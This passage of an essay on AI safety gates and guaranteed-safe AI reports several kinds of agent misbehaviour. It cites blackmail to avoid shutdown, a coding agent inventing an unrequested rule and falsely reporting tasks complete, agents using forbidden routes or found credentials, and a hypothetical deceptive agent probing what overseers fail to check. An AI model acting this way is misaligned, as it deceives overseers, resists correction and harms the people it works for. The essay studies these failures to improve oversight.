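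This limits general promises but leaves many individual rules enforceable. In the discussion of Dickson's essay, a defender of formal methods answers a similar objection by arguing that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary software, because they can design systems to be verifiable. Soteria's ban on loops in plans is an example of such a design choice.

When nobody knows which account of the world is right, a gate can use probabilities. Yoshua Bengio and colleagues take this approach in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024). Their proposed gate considers many theories that fit the data and rejects an action if the probability of harm is too high. For action *a*, data *D* and theories *T*, the average probability of harm is

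P(harm | a, D) = Σ P(T | D) P(harm | a, T).

Suppose there are ten equally likely theories. Nine predict no harm and the tenth predicts a 50% chance of it, so the average risk is 5%. If the tenth theory is true, the real risk is ten times the average. A cautious gate therefore needs an upper limit on the true risk as well as an average. If the true theory has probability w given the data, it contributes w times the true risk to the average, so the true risk is at most the average divided by w. Here that limit is 5% / 0.1 = 50%.

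Bengio and colleagues derive upper limits on the true risk, and a system could estimate these limits with enough computing power. They also suggest keeping several interpretations of the safety rule so that the AI doesn't commit to a wrong one. The simple limit above shows one weakness of such methods, because it becomes loose when the true theory seems unlikely and gives no protection if the true theory is missing from the list.

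#### Proofs about the physical world

A proof about a world model may not hold in reality if the model is wrong. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* quotes Dickson's example of the Perseverance Mars lander. Engineers had a guarantee that programming errors would not make its software fail, but no proof that the landing would succeed or that a defective transistor would not stop the computer. Hatfield-Dodds similarly argues that guaranteed safe AI only moves the problem to showing that the world model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would prefer to examine the possible threats directly.

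Supporters answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, a model might predict only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees. If that prediction is right, it can support a proof that a machine won't overheat, even if nobody has measured every starting condition. Engineers can also monitor the real system and switch to a backup when it departs from the model.

The guarantee depends on the model, so it makes sense to monitor whether the model still fits, though one commenter on *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* objects that such monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. The same commenter also raises a more serious objection, that useful models of this kind may not be feasible. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that if an AI can plan reliably enough to endanger humanity, accurate models of the relevant parts of the world must be possible.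 Even if that is true, people might not have such a model in time or be able to check it.

Small modelling errors also add up over long tasks. If the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each step, Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that a policy proved safe for n steps stays safe with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε at 0.1%, this is about 90% for 100 steps but 37% for 1,000. Re-verifying the agent at short intervals would help. Dantas and colleagues found that the guarantees of existing runtime monitors cover only single steps or short sequences, while many agents run for hundreds of steps.

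### Error rates that depend on the agent

A deterministic gate gives the same verdict on the same call in the same state, whichever agent proposes it. Its miss rate can still differ between agents, because the rate also depends on which harmful calls each agent makes.

Suppose the shop's gate catches every refund above the list price and misses every overpayment to a customer who used a voucher. These invented figures show how its miss rate could change:

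| Agent | Refunds above list price | Voucher overpayments | Harmful calls missed | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 90 | 10 | 10 | 10% |
| Trained to avoid refusals | 0 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| Also rewarded for satisfied customers | 0 | 60 | 60 | 100% |

Training the agent to avoid refusals raises the miss rate without increasing the loss, because the gate would have blocked the other 90 calls anyway. Rewarding it for customer satisfaction does increase the loss, because customers are more satisfied when they receive more than they paid. Training has favoured a mistake that the gate allows, without the agent intending to deceive anyone.

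Builders can reduce this problem by giving the agent fewer choices. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes accepting an answer only with a proof that it is both correct and the only correct answer. The AI could then only give that answer or decline. This could work for some calculations, but not for tasks like replying to a complaint, where there are usually many acceptable replies.

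### Staying useful

Supporters of guaranteed safe AI argue that the work takes less effort over time because developers can reuse the same specifications and methods for new models. Hatfield-Dodds doubts that software that people can fully specify will match machine learning on the tasks machine learning does best. If Hatfield-Dodds is right, companies will keep using agents for those tasks, and the agents will still carry risks.

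Cautious models also block useful work. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal to require DNA synthesis machines to prove that DNA is safe for humans before making it, which would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". The defenders' essay suggests a narrower test of whether a virus could enter human cells, but acknowledges that this would also reject some helpful gene therapies.

Refusing to act can be dangerous in itself. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car, whose controller nobody can safely switch off on the road. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) therefore compares the risk of giving a prediction with the risk of withholding it. Its guardrail withholds a prediction when

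logit P(H if given) − logit P(H if withheld) ≥ α,

where H is a harmful event that the designer has specified, α is the chosen threshold, and logit p is ln(p / (1 − p)). If giving the prediction raises the chance of harm from 0.1% to 0.2%, the difference is about 0.69. The paper notes that when withholding is itself risky, the right threshold needs separate analysis, and that an agent needs a cautious default action. For a car this might be to pull over, but for many tasks no harmless default exists.

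### What the gate stopped and what agents never tried

A log that shows no harmful effects can mean that the gate worked or that the agent never tried anything harmful. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (Dhuri, 2026) distinguishes these cases. The title refers to the text files developers use to give coding agents rules, such as a ban on using credentials they weren't given for the task.

Dhuri tested a one-page rules file with the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode, the last using a DeepSeek model. The agents did programming tasks with built-in temptations. In some tasks, the approved route to a service refused the request and the documentation mentioned a forbidden route. Other tasks offered a destructive shortcut or contained a planted instruction to send a secret token to another address. A gate in front of a fake service used a fixed list, not a model, to block forbidden requests.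 Dhuri switched off the agents' own permission prompts.

Agents working behind the gate attempted forbidden requests in 5 of 90 runs, and the gate blocked every forbidden request. Such requests reached the service in 7 of the 45 runs that had no gate and a neutral text in place of the rules, and the service refused them in 3 of those 7.

The difference between agents is more informative:

| Agent | Runs with an attempt, behind the gate | Runs where a request reached the service, no gate |
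|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 0 of 30 | 0 of 15 |
| Codex | 0 of 30 | 1 of 15 |
| OpenCode with DeepSeek | 5 of 30 | 6 of 15 |

The gate's record of forbidden effects was the same for all three agents, but only OpenCode depended on the gate. A company that looked only at harmful effects could not tell which agents were safe to use without a gate.

The study was meant to show whether the rules file changes what agents do, but it could not, because an error in the run script put both the runs with the file and the runs without it behind the gate. OpenCode attempted forbidden requests in three runs without the file and two with it, a difference too small to interpret. It seemed to follow the file in one respect. In all five relevant runs without the file, it used an access token it had found. With the file, it tried to use the token once, and the gate blocked the attempt.

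The study also included a problem that involved no forbidden request, so this gate could not catch it. On ordinary coding tasks, Codex passed 99.0% of Dhuri's hidden tests without the rules file and 67.7% with it. Codex had read one rule strictly and added a requirement that the tasks did not contain. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete while failing more than half of the hidden tests.

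### How far alignment training generalises

If gates can't do everything, developers need models with better dispositions. Alignment training is meant to produce these by making a model act as its developers intend, and it works in some cases. In an earlier study, models from several companies sometimes blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude why*, an Anthropic post, reports that Claude Opus 4 did this in up to 96% of trials, but that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has done it on the same test.

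In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) examined which kinds of training carry over to new situations. They trained older Claude models to advise people facing ethical dilemmas. This cut the models' own misbehaviour in a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, although giving advice is very different from acting as an agent. Training on stories about AIs behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

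Training directly on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits. So a developer who looked only at the score could think a model had learned a general principle when it had learned to handle only one kind of case. According to a DeepLearning.AI newsletter, *How Anthropic aligns its models*, the earlier problem arose partly because Anthropic's chat-based training did not cover agents that use tools.

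Another Anthropic study, *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026), trained models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave them identical alignment training. The models could end up with different values depending on the documents, so the alignment examples alone didn't determine how a model would behave in new cases.

In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote about the priorities of Anthropic's interpretability team and said that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. The false tip to the Philadelphia police fits this pattern. It came from Claude Haiku 4.5, the first model with a perfect score on the blackmail test, but that test had little to do with filling in forms on real websites.

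A proof about the model itself would give stronger assurance than either training or tests. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes what he calls a toy example. Researchers extracted a Python program from a small neural network that had learned to add numbers, then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly. Hatfield-Dodds points out that even a small language model, with a few billion parameters, is far too large for current proof tools.

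### Three agents behind the same gates

Suppose the shop tries three agents behind the same gates. Each refund must have an inspection record, be for the right product and not exceed the list price. The policy still contains the voucher mistake.

The **careless** agent tries to follow the shop's wishes but makes errors. The gates stop a refund with an extra zero and another for the wrong order, but they miss a voucher overpayment and a customer complaint left unanswered. The agent's errors don't depend on what the gates check, so test results are a fair guide to how often the gates will miss them, if the test complaints resemble the real ones.

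The overeager agent tries to please customers. When the gate refuses a refund because there is no inspection record, the agent sends the customer a 48-euro gift card, which the policy permits because nobody thought to restrict gift cards. The refusal leads the agent to a harmful action that the rules don't cover, so a stricter refund gate could result in more such gift cards.

A **deceptive** agent conceals a goal of its own. It may deliberately look for whatever its overseers fail to check, so we cannot infer its rate of harm from the rate of honest mistakes. Good behaviour in staging is also weak evidence that the agent is safe, since a model may recognise a test.

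| Premise | Careless | Overeager | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gate checks every action | Fails for messages and omissions | Fails for messages too | Fails wherever coverage is incomplete |
| The specification covers every harm | Fails for vouchers | Fails for gift cards | Fails wherever a rule is missing |
| The gate judges correctly | Holds for simple rules | Holds for simple rules | Holds only where the check is exact and its facts are reliable |
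| Errors don't depend on the agent's behaviour | Mostly holds | Fails after refusals | Fails |
| The agent stays useful | Holds if refusals explain the error | Partly, as it meets more refusals | May seem to hold, but usefulness is no evidence of trustworthiness |

When a rule is missing, the careless agent loses the shop money only if a complaint the rule would have covered happens to arrive. With the other two agents, the loss also depends on what the agent is trying to achieve.

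The three agents would differ much less in safety in the theorem-proving system. The system accepts only proofs, and an invalid proof fails whether its author was careless or dishonest. Someone would still need to check that the proof is of the statement people wanted.

### A simple model of expected loss

The shop can estimate the combined effect of its model and gates by adding up the losses from each class of harm:

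L = Σ aᵢmᵢhᵢ.

Here aᵢ is the number of harmful attempts in class i, mᵢ is the share the gate misses, and hᵢ is the average loss per miss. The numbers below are invented and apply to 10,000 complaints.

| Harm | Attempts | Miss rate | Loss per miss (euros) | Expected loss (euros) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refund above the price | 50 | 2% | 400 | 400 |
| Refund on the wrong order | 100 | 60% | 50 | 3,000 |
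| False statement to a customer | 80 | 95% | 50 | 3,800 |
| Deletion of the live database | 0.02 | 10% | 1,000,000 | 2,000 |
| **Total** | | | | **9,200** |

Without gates, every miss rate would be 100% and the loss would total 49,000 euros. The gates therefore prevent most of that loss, even though they miss nearly all false statements.

Halving the attempts in a class reduces the loss as much as halving its miss rate, so the choice depends on which is easier to reduce. For wrong orders, that is probably the miss rate, because the gate can compare the product in the complaint with the one on the order. If this cuts the miss rate from 60% to 10%, the shop saves 2,500 euros. Further work on refunds above the price can save at most 400 euros, because the gate already catches nearly all of them.

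A gate can do little about false statements unless it has the facts to check them against. If the shop can't supply those facts, it needs a model that makes fewer false statements. A model that made a quarter as many would cut the expected loss by 2,850 euros. With both improvements, the loss would fall from 9,200 to 3,850 euros, of which 2,000 would come from the possible deletion of the database.

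That last figure is also the least certain. An attempt rate of 0.02 in 10,000 is one attempt in 500,000 complaints. To be 95% confident that the true rate is no higher, the shop would have to handle about 1.5 million complaints without seeing an attempt, assuming the complaints are independent and the agent's behaviour doesn't change. The estimate would mean little for a deceptive agent. If such an agent made one attempt in 10,000 complaints and the gate missed half such attempts, the expected loss from deletion would be 500,000 euros.

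The shop can reduce this risk without knowing the attempt rate. A backup that the agent cannot reach might cut the loss per deletion from 1,000,000 euros to 20,000. The expected loss from deletion would then fall from 2,000 euros to 40 at the original rates, and from 500,000 to 10,000 with the deceptive agent.
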